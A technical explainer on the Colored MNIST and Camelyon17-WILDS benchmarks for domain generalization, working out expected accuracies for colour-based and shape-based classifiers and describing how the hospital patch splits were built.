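# Colored MNIST and Camelyon17 as tests of domain generalization: what each measures and what neither can show

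## What the two benchmarks are meant to measure

Researchers use the image datasets Colored MNIST and Camelyon17-WILDS to compare methods for domain generalization, which means training a classifier on data from several sources so that it predicts well on a new one. Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits in red or green, and the relation between colour and label changes between training and test. Camelyon17-WILDS consists of small microscope images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, and the test images come from a hospital that is absent from the training set. Domain generalization is needed when developers cannot collect training data from every place where a classifier will run. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) point out in *WILDS* that medicine is a typical case, because developers often train on patients from a few hospitals and hope to serve many more.

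### Cows, camels and what ordinary training learns

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019), the paper that introduced Colored MNIST, begins with a thought experiment. A neural network is trained on labeled photographs of cows and camels, in which most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. It reaches a low training error but fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach, because it has learned to classify green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

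Real systems behave this way too. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial image tagger on photographs of cows. It labeled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. Its top five labels for a cow on a beach were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". They then measured the effect with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. A classifier trained on ten locations in the American Southwest misclassified 19% of new animal photographs from those locations and 41% of those from other locations in the same region, with the same species.

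Nothing went wrong in the training itself. The usual procedure, empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the predictor $f$ with the smallest average loss over the pooled training examples:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, and $\ell$ a loss that grows as the prediction gets worse. The formula contains no term for where an image came from, or for why some part of it predicts the label. If grass predicts "cow" in the pooled photographs, a predictor that uses grass has a lower average loss, so ERM selects it. That is sensible as long as future photographs come from the same mixture.

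Grass is a spurious feature in this example, meaning an input property whose relation to the label changes from one source to another. The animal's shape is a stable feature because its relation to the label is the same everywhere. A spurious correlation can be strong and have a clear cause. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognize collapsed lungs in chest images. Many of the images with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can score well on such data but miss patients who have not yet been treated.

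### Why the training data stays in separate domains

A domain, or "environment" in the literature on invariance, is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a camera location or a rule for colouring digits. Held-out data from the training domains is in-distribution (ID), and data from any other domain is out-of-distribution (OOD).

A learning algorithm trained on a single pooled set of photographs can't tell that grass is a worse clue than the outline of a cow, since both predict the label. Arjovsky and colleagues suppose that 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pasture, and 90% of those from another. If the two sets are pooled in equal parts, the figure is 85%, and grass looks like a reliable clue. The difference between the two countries' percentages is the only evidence in the data that the link between grass and cows is unstable. Any other evidence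 has to come from prior knowledge about cows.

Data is commonly shuffled before it is split into training and test sets. The handwriting samples behind MNIST, the standard collection of digit images, came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that both sets held similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the test easier to pass, but it also removes the information about what is stable from writer to writer.

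A small regression problem from Arjovsky and colleagues shows in numbers how the evidence works. Let $X_1$ be a random quantity with variance $\sigma^2$. Let $Y$ equal $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and let $X_2$ equal $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. So $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect of it. The task is to predict $Y$, and there are two training domains, one with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and one with $\sigma^2 = 20$. Their formulas for the best linear predictor give these coefficients:

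| Inputs in the regression | Domain with $\sigma^2 = 10$ | Domain with $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ alone | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ alone | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ alone has the same coefficient in both domains. ERM on the pooled data still puts almost all its weight on $X_2$, which follows $Y$ far more closely than $X_1$ does. If $X_2$ is fixed at one million in a new domain, whatever the value of $Y$, the ERM predictions are wrong by more than 900,000, while the rule based on $X_1$ works as before. The small difference between 0.952 and 0.976 in the training data was a sign of this problem, but only a method that treats the two domains separately could detect it.

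How much can be learned from comparing domains depends on how they differ. Two random halves of one dataset follow the same distribution, so comparing them can't expose spurious correlations. Splitting a dataset by an arbitrary variable creates differences, but it can also introduce new spurious correlations and break the stable relation that the comparison was meant to find. A spurious feature that behaves the same way in every training domain will also look stable. For example, if three hospitals use the same scanner, comparing their data can't show that the scanner matters.

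### The goal, and two problems that resemble it

Arjovsky and colleagues state the aim of domain generalization as a worst case. Write $R^e(f)$ for the risk of predictor $f$ in domain $e$, which is its expected loss on data from that domain, and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ for the set of all domains that the predictor might meet, the training domains among them. The quantity to make small is

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f), \qquad R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\right]$$

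In words: find the domain where the predictor does worst, and choose the predictor for which that worst result is least bad.

One could instead minimize the average risk over domains. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, object that a predictor with a low average risk can still do badly on a large share of the domains. They also find minimizing the worst-case risk too cautious, because the choice of predictor can then depend on a domain that will probably never occur. They assume that domains are drawn at random from some distribution and propose minimizing the level of risk that the predictor stays below with a chosen probability $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 is the same as minimizing the worst-case risk.

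Training data alone cannot solve any version of the problem. Eastwood and colleagues note that the worst-case version is impossible to solve without restrictions on how domains may differ. Suppose, for example, that two domains contain the same images from two classes, but every label is reversed in the second. A classifier that is right 90% of the time in one is right 10% of the time in the other, and no classifier can guarantee better than 50% in both. So each method has to assume that something does not change across domains. Arjovsky and colleagues assume that the average relation between the label and its direct causes stays the same, while other relations may change. Other methods make different assumptions, and a benchmark score depends in part on whether a method's assumption suits the dataset.

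The benchmarks also can't measure the maximum error over all domains. In their standard forms, both datasets have one test domain, and the score is average accuracy on that domain. The error there is a lower bound on the maximum, so a poor score proves that worst-case performance is poor, but a model with a good score could still do badly in another domain.

Domain generalization is easily confused with domain adaptation, in which the method also receives unlabelled data from the test domain during training. In domain generalization, as *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) defines it, the training data includes nothing from the test domain, labelled or not. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added about 600,000 unlabelled patches from the test hospital to Camelyon17-WILDS without changing the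 labelled data or the scoring. Two papers can therefore report accuracy on the same test images after solving different problems, and Sagawa and colleagues ask researchers to note which unlabelled data they used for each result. In their study, Camelyon17-WILDS was one of only two datasets on which methods using unlabelled data clearly beat ordinary training.

In subpopulation shift, by contrast, every group in the test data also appears in training, and only the proportions change. Koh and colleagues give the example of a classifier for toxic online comments, where the groups are comments that mention particular demographic identities. Researchers usually score such a classifier on the group where it performs worst, whereas in domain generalization they usually report average error on the unseen domains.

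### One controlled shift and one from practice

The task in Colored MNIST is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. In training, colour agrees with the label more often than digit shape does, and in the test domain the colour rule reverses. In experiments by Arjovsky and colleagues, an ERM classifier was right on 17% of the test images, where guessing would give 50%. Because the designers wrote the colouring rule, they know that colour is the spurious feature, and a classifier trained on grey images shows what accuracy is possible without colour.

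Camelyon17-WILDS is part of WILDS, a collection of ten datasets with shifts that occur in real applications. Its inputs are 96-by-96-pixel patches cut from scanned slides of lymph nodes, and the label records whether a patch contains tumour tissue. A classifier is trained on patches from three hospitals and tested on patches from another. The hospitals differ in their patients and in how they stain and scan the tissue. Earlier work on similar data suggests that staining accounts for most of the variation, but nobody designed this shift or has a complete list of what changes.

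Papers often report both benchmarks because each makes up for a weakness of the other. The synthetic shift in Colored MNIST allows a controlled experiment. If accuracy on the reversed colours rises from far below chance to near that of the grey-image classifier, the new classifier has largely stopped using colour. But Koh and colleagues warn that robustness to an artificial shift need not carry over to natural ones, citing a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset and consistently harmed it on satellite images. Camelyon17 tests a natural shift, between hospitals, but a gain in accuracy on it does not show why the classifier improved.

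The benchmarks also differ in whether methods may use prior knowledge. Anyone can solve Colored MNIST by removing the colour, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz think methods should not use that kind of knowledge there. The benchmark is meant to test whether a method can discover by itself that colour is unstable. They consider prior knowledge legitimate on data from natural processes. For Camelyon17, a pathologist's knowledge of stains is an obvious candidate.

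Success on one dataset has not reliably predicted success on the other kind of data. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that most leading methods had been demonstrated on variants of MNIST, and contrasts their results on the "contrived" Colored MNIST with their poor performance on real-world data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine methods on seven datasets and found that carefully tuned ERM matched or outperformed the specialized methods, which is why ERM is the baseline to beat. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2021), Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues ran the same methods on both datasets and found different causes of failure. On Colored MNIST, most methods made the internal features similar across the training domains but not in the test domain. On Camelyon17, making features similar across domains degraded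 them for the unseen hospital.

Both datasets are still used in 2026. *HypCBC* (2026) calls Camelyon17-WILDS a standard benchmark for tissue images, and *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) uses the network design from the original Colored MNIST experiment. However, the task can differ between papers that use the same dataset name. For Camelyon17, *Simple, Safe, and Overlooked* (2026) trains on four hospitals instead of three. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), a classifier on grey images reaches 93% accuracy on a dataset called ColoredMNIST, although label noise in the original limits any classifier that ignores colour to 75%.

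*Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) proposes a method that finds the internal features most strongly correlated with the label and adds noise to them during training, so that the classifier relies on them less. Compared with ERM, it raised test accuracy from 27.3% to 71.5% on a version of Colored MNIST, and from 81.6% to 83.3% on Camelyon17-WILDS, with a spread of about two points around the higher figure. The 44-point gain on Colored MNIST is far too large to be chance, and it shows that the classifier uses colour much less. But the method assumes that the most predictive features are spurious, which is true of Colored MNIST by design and could be false elsewhere. The classifier was also trained on Colored MNIST under a single colouring rule, so the method had no differences between domains to learn from, and the experiment is not domain generalization in the strict sense.

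The gain of 1.6 points is harder to interpret. The classifier may rely less on features specific to particular hospitals, its settings may happen to suit this one test hospital, or the gain may be due to lucky random seeds. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic doubt in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that many popular benchmarks contain no shift that makes a classifier less accurate for using spurious features, in which case a high score cannot show that a method has removed them. When a method scores higher than ERM on one of these two datasets, what does that show about the method, and how much of it would still be true at the next hospital?

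## Building Colored MNIST and working out the possible scores

Every probability in Colored MNIST was chosen when the dataset was designed, so we can calculate how accurate a classifier will be if it uses only colour or only digit shape. Those accuracies make a reported score much easier to interpret.

### The recipe

Arjovsky and colleagues start from the grey digit images of MNIST and apply four steps to each one:

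1. Give the image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the classifier has to predict.
3. Copy the final label into a colour code, and flip the code with a probability that depends on the domain: 0.2 in one training domain, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test domain.
4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

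The noise in step 2 makes shape a weaker cue than colour. A classifier that reads every digit correctly is right only 75% of the time, because a quarter of the labels no longer match the digit, whereas colour matches the label in 80% or 90% of the training images. Without the noise, that classifier would always be right, and ordinary training would favour shape. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) also explains that these numbers make colour more predictive than the digits.

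Colour is also easier to learn than the digit's shape. In the version that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use, an image is two grids of 28 by 28 numbers, one for each colour. A network can find the colour by checking which grid is empty, while reading the digit requires distinguishing similar shapes, such as a 4 and a 9. *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022) gives this as a reason the task is much harder than a synthetic problem with simple numerical inputs.

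The order of steps 2 and 3 matters, and a new implementation can easily get it wrong. The colour must depend on the final label, including its noise. If a programmer sets it from the preliminary label instead, with an average flip rate of 0.15, colour matches the final label in 67.5% of the images, less often than shape does. It also adds no information for a classifier that can already read the digit, because it is only a noisy copy of the digit's class. ERM would learn shape on such a dataset, so the benchmark would not test whether a method can avoid relying on colour.

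Training uses two colour flip rates so that a method can detect that colour is unstable. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, while shape matches it 75% of the time in both. With about 19,000 training images per domain, roughly the number in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's version, the sampling error of the ten-point difference between the colour rates is about 0.4 points. The difference is therefore easy to detect, and a lack of evidence doesn't explain a method's failure on Colored MNIST.

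In the test domain, the flip rate of 0.9 reverses the colour rule, so colour matches the label in only 10% of the images. A classifier that relies on colour therefore scores far below chance, and only a classifier that has learned the colour rule can score that low. If colour were random at test, the same classifier would score 50%, as would one that had learned nothing.

Everything else stays the same. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the distribution of digit shapes and the share of each label are identical in all three domains, so methods that align features within each class could solve the task as well as IRM. They add that these methods would fail if the mix of digits also changed between domains.

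Papers describe the domains in different notations, and "0.9" can mean opposite things. For Arjovsky and colleagues it is the flip rate of the test domain. In *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, 90% is the rate at which colour and label agree in a training domain. A third notation uses signed percentages:

| Colour flip rate | Colour agrees with label | Signed name | Role in the original experiment |
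|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | +90% | training |
| 0.2 | 80% | +80% | training |
| 0.9 | 10% | −90% | test |

Authors often call these percentages correlations, but they are not correlation coefficients. With balanced classes the coefficients are 0.8, 0.6 and −0.8.

### Why the best pooled classifier follows colour

The noise in the label and the noise in the colour come from separate random draws. Among images with the same final label, shape and colour are therefore independent, and the probabilities multiply. If the two training domains are equally large, colour is right in 85% of the pooled images, and the possible cases have these shares:

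| Which cue gives the right label | Pooled training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| Only colour | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| Only shape | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| Neither | 3.75% | 22.5% |

Which cue a classifier follows only matters when the two conflict, as they do in 32.5% of the training images. Colour is right in about two thirds of those conflicts, so the classifier with the fewest errors on the pooled data always follows colour.

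Log-odds show how much room there is for shape to change the decision. A cue that is right with probability $p$ has log-odds of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is $\ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73$ for colour and $\ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10$ for shape. Because the cues are independent given the label, the log-odds add up:

$$\ln\frac{P(y=1 \mid x)}{P(y=0 \mid x)} = \pm 1.73 \pm 1.10$$

The first sign is positive for a red digit and the second is positive for a digit from 5 to 9. The sum always has the sign of the colour term. Its size is 2.83, or 94% confidence, when colour and shape agree, and 0.64, or 65% confidence, when they conflict. Shape affects the best classifier's confidence but never its choice of label, so the classifier's accuracy on the training distribution is 85%, the same as using colour alone.

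The training loss depends on a network's confidence as well as its decision, so learning shape still helps ERM lower it. The lowest possible cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is 0.42 with colour alone and 0.35 with colour and shape. So a network can learn to read digits quite well and still score 10% on the test domain.

A classifier trained on any weighting of the two training domains follows colour when colour and shape disagree, because colour is the stronger predictor in both. Its log-odds are 1.39 in the +80% domain and 2.20 in the +90% domain, compared with 1.10 for shape. Minimizing the error in the worse domain leads to the same decisions, since colour is right at least 80% of the time in each domain and shape only 75%. A classifier that follows shape instead has training accuracy ten points lower.

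### Reading a test score

These are the accuracies of some simple rules:

| Rule | Pooled training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Follow shape, with perfect reading of digits | 75% | 75% |
| Follow colour | 85% | 10% |
| Follow the reverse of colour | 15% | 90% |
| Guess | 50% | 50% |

Trained networks usually fall somewhere between the first two rows. Let $s$ be the share of conflicting images on which a model follows colour, and suppose that it reads digits perfectly. Where the cues agree, it makes no difference which one the model follows. Its accuracy is therefore a weighted average of the two rules' accuracies:

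$$\text{test accuracy} = (1-s)\cdot 0.75 + s \cdot 0.10 = 0.75 - 0.65\,s$$

Arjovsky and colleagues report average test accuracies of 17.1% for ERM and 66.9% for IRM over ten runs of the original experiment. The formula gives $s = 0.89$ for ERM and $s = 0.12$ for IRM, which means that the ERM network followed colour in about nine of ten conflicts and the IRM network in about one of eight.

Real networks misclassify some digits. The grey-image network in the same experiment reached 73.0% on the test domain, so it correctly sorted about 96% of the digits into 0–4 or 5–9. Using 0.73 instead of 0.75 leaves the ERM estimate at 89% and lowers the IRM estimate to 10%.

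A network trained with a penalty may read digits worse than the grey-image network does, and the test score alone can't separate that problem from reliance on colour. Training accuracy helps here. Errors in reading digits lower both scores equally on the images where the model follows shape, so they cancel in the difference:

$$\text{training accuracy} - \text{test accuracy} = 0.75\,s$$

IRM's training accuracy was 70.8%, 3.9 points above its test accuracy, so $s$ is about 0.05. Its test accuracy was 8.1 points below the 75% ceiling, and about five of those points would then come from misread digits and three from colour. This split is rough because test accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, but it suggests that IRM's remaining problem in that experiment was largely ordinary underfitting.

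The same calculation doesn't work for ERM, whose training accuracy was 87.4%. No rule can get more than 85% of fresh training-domain images right, so the network must have memorized some of the noisy labels. To do that, it had to use details of the images other than colour. This may be why ERM scored 17.1% at test rather than 10%, since those details would outweigh colour on some test images.

A score near 50% can come from a model that has learned nothing or from one that follows colour in 38% of the conflicts. Training accuracy would be about 50% for the first model and 79% for the second. A test accuracy well above 75% probably means that information from the test domain has leaked into training or model selection. Only a classifier that uses colour in reverse can score that high, and nothing in the two original training domains supports such a rule.

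The test domain is also not the worst case. If colour always gave the wrong label, a classifier that followed only colour would be wrong on every image. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) calculates the highest error that trained classifiers could have when the colouring rule may change freely. This error is about 95% for ERM and 65% for IRM, compared with 25% for a classifier on grey images. If full reversal is the worst rule, an error of 65% means that this IRM classifier followed colour on about half of the images where colour and digit shape indicated different labels. On the usual test domain it would score around 40%, far below the 66.9% that IRM scored in the original experiment.

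### The DomainBed version

Many later papers use Colored MNIST through DomainBed, the software that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote for their comparison of methods. DomainBed changes the original experiment by pooling all 70,000 MNIST images and dividing them among the three domains, with no image in more than one. It also uses a small convolutional network instead of the simpler fully connected one that Arjovsky and colleagues used. Most importantly, it holds out each domain in turn, trains on the other two and reports the average of the three test accuracies.

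This last change turns two of the three rounds into a different problem. When the reversed domain is in the training set, its colour rule cancels that of the other training domain, and ERM has little to gain from colour:

| Held-out domain | Colour agreement in training | Pooled agreement | Colour log-odds | Best pooled classifier follows | Expected accuracy | ERM in DomainBed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
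| +90% | 80% and 10% | 45% | −0.20 | shape | 75% | 72.7% |
| +80% | 90% and 10% | 50% | 0 | shape | 75% | 73.2% |
| −90% | 90% and 80% | 85% | 1.73 | colour | 10% | 10.0% |
| Average | | | | | 53.3% | 52.0% |

The calculation predicts each of ERM's scores to within 2.3 points. ERM averages about 52% because it nearly solves the task on two domains and fails completely on the third. Its score of 10.0% on the −90% domain means the network followed colour in almost every case where colour and digit shape pointed to different labels.

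A classifier that guesses at random would average 50% across the three domains, only two points below ERM, although the two behave very differently. A classifier that reads digits perfectly and ignores colour would average 75%. Almost all of the room for improvement is in the −90% domain, where a gain of three points raises the average by one. A DomainBed average of 52% isn't comparable with the 66.9% that IRM reached in the original paper, because that figure is the accuracy on the −90% domain alone.

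Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested fourteen methods in the 2021 version of their study. When they selected models using data from the training domains, thirteen averaged between 51.4% and 52.1% accuracy, including ERM at 51.5%. The exception was adaptive risk minimization (ARM), which averaged 56.2%. ARM adjusts its predictions using a batch of unlabelled images from the test domain.

The results for each domain show where ARM's advantage comes from. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022) tests its own method, TCRI, alongside several others on the same three domains. TCRI learns one set of features that should be stable and another that may be specific to a domain, and penalizes statistical dependence between the two sets among images with the same label.

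| Classifier | +90% | +80% | −90% | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.8% | 72.8% | 10.0% | 51.5% | 10.0% |
| ARM | 81.9% | 74.5% | 10.2% | 55.6% | 10.2% |
| TCRI | 54.7% | 60.1% | 53.0% | 55.9% | 53.0% |
| Perfect reading of digits, no colour | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

ARM, which has the highest average in the 2021 comparison, scores 81.9% on the +90% domain. Shape alone allows only 75%, so ARM must be using colour there, the feature that the benchmark is supposed to penalise. It can do so because its training domains contain both colour rules. In a batch of unlabelled images, high digits are mostly red under one rule and mostly green under the other, and this can reveal which rule applies. When the −90% domain is held out, both training domains have the same rule and ARM does no better than ERM.

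TCRI has nearly the same average accuracy as ARM, but its accuracy varies much less across domains. Salaudeen and Koyejo take this consistency as evidence that TCRI uses stable information, and they argue that the lowest accuracy over the domains is more informative than the average. ARM's failure does show up in its lowest accuracy. But a classifier that guesses would also have similar accuracies in every domain, and its lowest would be about 50%, far above ERM's 10.0% and only three points below TCRI's. Both the average and the lowest accuracy need to be compared with the 50% from guessing and the 75% ceiling.

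Anyone who reimplements this version should check the settings in the code. The text of the 2020 paper by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz lists domains of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 and digits in red or blue, but its result tables have 0.2 as the middle value. The value they used can't be determined from ERM's scores, because with 0.3 the best pooled classifier would still follow shape in two rounds and colour in the third, and the expected average would again be 53.3%.

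### What added domains change

If ERM fails because both training domains have the same colour rule, more domains should help only when some of them have the opposite rule. The calculation gives a threshold. ERM's best classifier switches to shape once colour agrees with the label in less than 75% of the pooled training images. Starting from 85% agreement and mixing in a share $x$ of images from the −90% domain, the condition is

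$$0.85\,(1-x) + 0.10\,x < 0.75$$

which holds when $x$ is greater than about 0.13. If just over an eighth of the training images came from the reversed domain, ordinary training would in principle solve the task.

Salaudeen and Koyejo tested this idea with a fourth domain. In one experiment the new domain was +70%, where colour follows the usual rule but less reliably. In the other it was −80%, where the rule is reversed. They again held out each domain in turn. For ERM on the held-out −90% domain, the results were:

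| Training domains | Pooled colour agreement | Expected accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +90%, +80% | 85% | 10% | 26.5% |
| +90%, +80%, +70% | 80% | 10% | 16.3% |
| +90%, +80%, −80% | 63% | 75% | 52.6% |

The first value is 26.5% rather than 10.0% because Salaudeen and Koyejo selected these models by their accuracy on held-out data from the test domain, which favours models that happen to use colour less. ERM's accuracy fell when they added a third training domain with the usual colour rule, and doubled when the added domain had the reversed rule.

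ERM still fell more than 20 points short of the expected 75% in the last case, and the pooled agreement can't fully explain why. When Salaudeen and Koyejo held out −80% in this experiment, colour agreed with the label in 60% of the training images and ERM scored 64.2%. When they held out +70% in the other experiment, the pooled agreement was also 60%, but ERM scored 73.3%. Tuning may be part of the reason. With the original three domains, +90% held out and model selection on test-domain data, their ERM reached only 61.9%, while Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got 72.3% in the same round after trying twenty sets of hyperparameters. Each new result also comes from only three trials. The direction of the effect agrees with the arithmetic, but the exact accuracies are less reliable.

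A method that puts more weight on the domains with the largest errors reached 71.4% on −90% when −80% was among the training domains. No weighting could achieve this in the original experiment, where colour is the better cue in every training domain. A single reversed domain makes the task much easier because the training data then includes an example of the reversal. Without it, the only sign that the rule might reverse is the difference between 80% and 90%.

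Salaudeen and Koyejo cite theoretical work in which ERM is the best worst-case choice when the test domain is a mixture of the training domains. The +80% domain in DomainBed is such a mixture, with seven parts +90% to one part −90%, and ERM does well on it. The −90% domain is far from any mixture of +90% and +80%. Salaudeen and Koyejo suggest that ERM may look strong on many benchmarks because the test domains are of the easier kind, like +80%.

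### Other datasets with the same name

Researchers have changed almost every part of the recipe but kept the name, sometimes spelled slightly differently. The table lists some of these versions and the calculated test accuracy for each cue.

| Source | What differs from the original | Shape only | Colour only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arjovsky and colleagues | (original) | 75% | 10% | 50% |
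| *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* | Colour agreement of 95% and 70% in training; a validation domain with 20% | 75% | 10% | 50% |
| *On Learning Domain-Invariant Representations for Transfer Learning with Multiple Sources* (2021) | Seven training domains with random agreement between 60% and 100%; two test domains | 75% | 5% and 70% | 50% |
| *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization* (2021) | A sample of 5,000 MNIST images | 75% | depends on the domain | 50% |
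| *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* (2022) | Ten classes, one for each digit | about 75% | about 10% | 10% |
| *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) | Only the digits 5, 6 and 9; random colour codes; no label noise | 100% | 0% | 33% |

Some of these changes alter which methods can succeed. In *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, colour predicts the label correctly for only 70% of the images in one training domain, while shape does so for 75% in both. A method that minimizes the error in the worst training domain should therefore rely on shape, whereas in the original it should rely on colour. Colour's accuracy also differs by 25 points between the training domains, instead of ten. The validation domain already has the reversed colour rule, so choosing hyperparameters there will favour models that avoid colour.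 A high score is easier to get on this version than on the original, even though the test domain is identical.

*On Learning Domain-Invariant Representations for Transfer Learning with Multiple Sources* uses two test domains. In one, colour matches the label in 70% of images, so a classifier that uses only colour scores just five points lower than one that reads every digit correctly. This domain can hardly show whether a method has stopped using colour. In the other, colour matches the label in only 5% of images, which makes reliance on colour even easier to detect than in the original Colored MNIST.

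The number of classes changes what a low score means. On the ten-class version in *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization*, five training methods with ordinary random batches scored between 12.5% and 21.1%. These scores are slightly above the 10% expected by chance, and alone they don't show whether a classifier relies on colour or has learned very little. On a two-class version, where chance is 50%, the same scores would show that the classifiers had learned the colour rule.

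The dataset in *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* has little in common with the original Colored MNIST apart from digits and colours. Each colour is a random list of 50 numbers, and each digit has two colours in training. One evaluation set uses colours that never appeared in training, and another gives each digit the training colours of a different digit. Colour and shape both identify the digit perfectly in training, so a classifier that uses shape instead of colour loses no training accuracy, whereas in the original it loses ten points.

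When a paper doesn't state its settings fully, the accuracy of a classifier trained on grey images puts an upper limit on the label noise. With the original noise, that accuracy can't be much above 75%. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* reports 93%, so at most about 7% of its labels disagree with the digit. The log-odds of the label given the shape are then at least 2.59, compared with 2.20 for a colour that is right 90% of the time. With the original colour rates and so little noise, the best pooled classifier would follow shape, and ERM could do well at test.

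## Building the Camelyon17 hospital split

Anyone can rebuild Colored MNIST from four probabilities, but turning tissue slides into the Camelyon17-WILDS benchmark required many choices. Some of those choices probably make the benchmark harder than generalizing to a typical new hospital, while others make it much easier than a pathologist's work.

### From glass slides to tumour outlines

To find out whether breast cancer has spread, a surgeon removes the sentinel lymph node, the one cancer cells are most likely to have reached. A pathologist examines thin, stained sections of it under a microscope. In *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*, Litjens, Bandi and colleagues (2018) describe how they collected and scanned such sections for two public competitions. The second, CAMELYON17, had 1,000 slides, 200 from each of five Dutch hospitals.

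Competitors had to predict a patient's lymph node stage, which depends mostly on how many nodes contain metastases (deposits of cancer that has spread) and how large these are. A macro-metastasis is wider than 2 mm, a micro-metastasis is between 0.2 and 2 mm, and anything smaller counts as isolated tumour cells. The organisers created each artificial "patient" by grouping five slides from one hospital, and they chose the groups to cover the different stages. They also picked slides to include plenty of metastases, because most sentinel nodes have none.

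To train a patch classifier, researchers need to know where the tumour is on each slide, but only 50 of the 1,000 slides have tumour outlines, ten from each hospital. Experienced observers drew the outlines and a second person checked them, using a neighbouring section with a different stain that makes metastases much easier to see. Koh and colleagues built Camelyon17-WILDS from these 50 slides.

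The slides from the five hospitals were scanned on three scanner models. Radboud University Medical Center scanned its own slides and those of two other hospitals on the same model, and the remaining two hospitals each used a different one. The released patches carry a hospital number but no name, and Siddique, Siddique and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Field for Histopathology*, report that no authenticated key links the two. A user can't tell from the numbers alone whether the three training hospitals cover one, two or all three scanner models. If they cover only one, no method could learn from the training data that scanners differ.

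### Cutting and labelling the patches

A pixel in the original scans covers about a quarter of a micrometre. Koh and colleagues used a version reduced by a factor of four in each direction, so that a pixel covers about one micrometre. They moved a window of 96 by 96 pixels across each slide in steps of 32 pixels and looked only at the central 32-by-32 square to decide what to do with it:

- If at least one pixel of the square lies inside a tumour outline, the patch gets the label "tumour".
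- If the square has no tumour pixel and at least 20% of it is tissue, the label is "normal".
- If it has no tumour pixel and less than 20% tissue, they discard the patch.

An automatic brightness threshold (Otsu's method) separates tissue from background. Without the 20% rule, many "normal" patches would show mostly empty glass, which is easy to recognise.

The central square is about 30 micrometres wide, and a single tumour pixel among its 1,024 is enough to label the patch as tumour. The rest of the patch gives the classifier some context but doesn't affect the label, so a "normal" patch can contain tumour near its edge, as Siddique and colleagues point out. Two windows one step apart share two thirds of their pixels and can still have different labels. At the border of a tumour, the label depends on where an observer drew the line, and moving that line by a micrometre or two can change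 it. Even an excellent classifier will therefore get some border patches wrong.

### Equal numbers of tumour and normal patches

About 95% of the patches on a slide are normal, according to Sagawa and colleagues. Koh and colleagues kept nearly all the tumour patches and drew normal ones at random until each hospital had equal numbers of both in every split. At that ratio, this would mean discarding about 18 of every 19 normal patches. Average accuracy is easy to interpret on the balanced data because guessing gives 50%.

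Balancing also makes each hospital's total patch count twice its tumour patch count. The validation and test hospitals each contributed ten slides, but the validation hospital has 34,904 patches and the test hospital has 85,054, because tumours cover more area on the test hospital's slides.

The classes are balanced within each hospital but not within each slide, and slides with large tumours supply most of the tumour patches. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, tested how well classifiers transfer between the five hospitals and considered dividing each hospital's data by slide. The resulting subsets would have ranged from 0.1% to 83% tumour patches, so Koyun divided the data by patch instead.

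### Who is in which set

| Set | Hospital number in the data | Slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0, 3 and 4 | 30 | 302,436 |
| ID validation | 0, 3 and 4 | the same 30 | 33,560 |
| OOD validation | 1 | 10 | 34,904 |
| Test | 2 | 10 | 85,054 |

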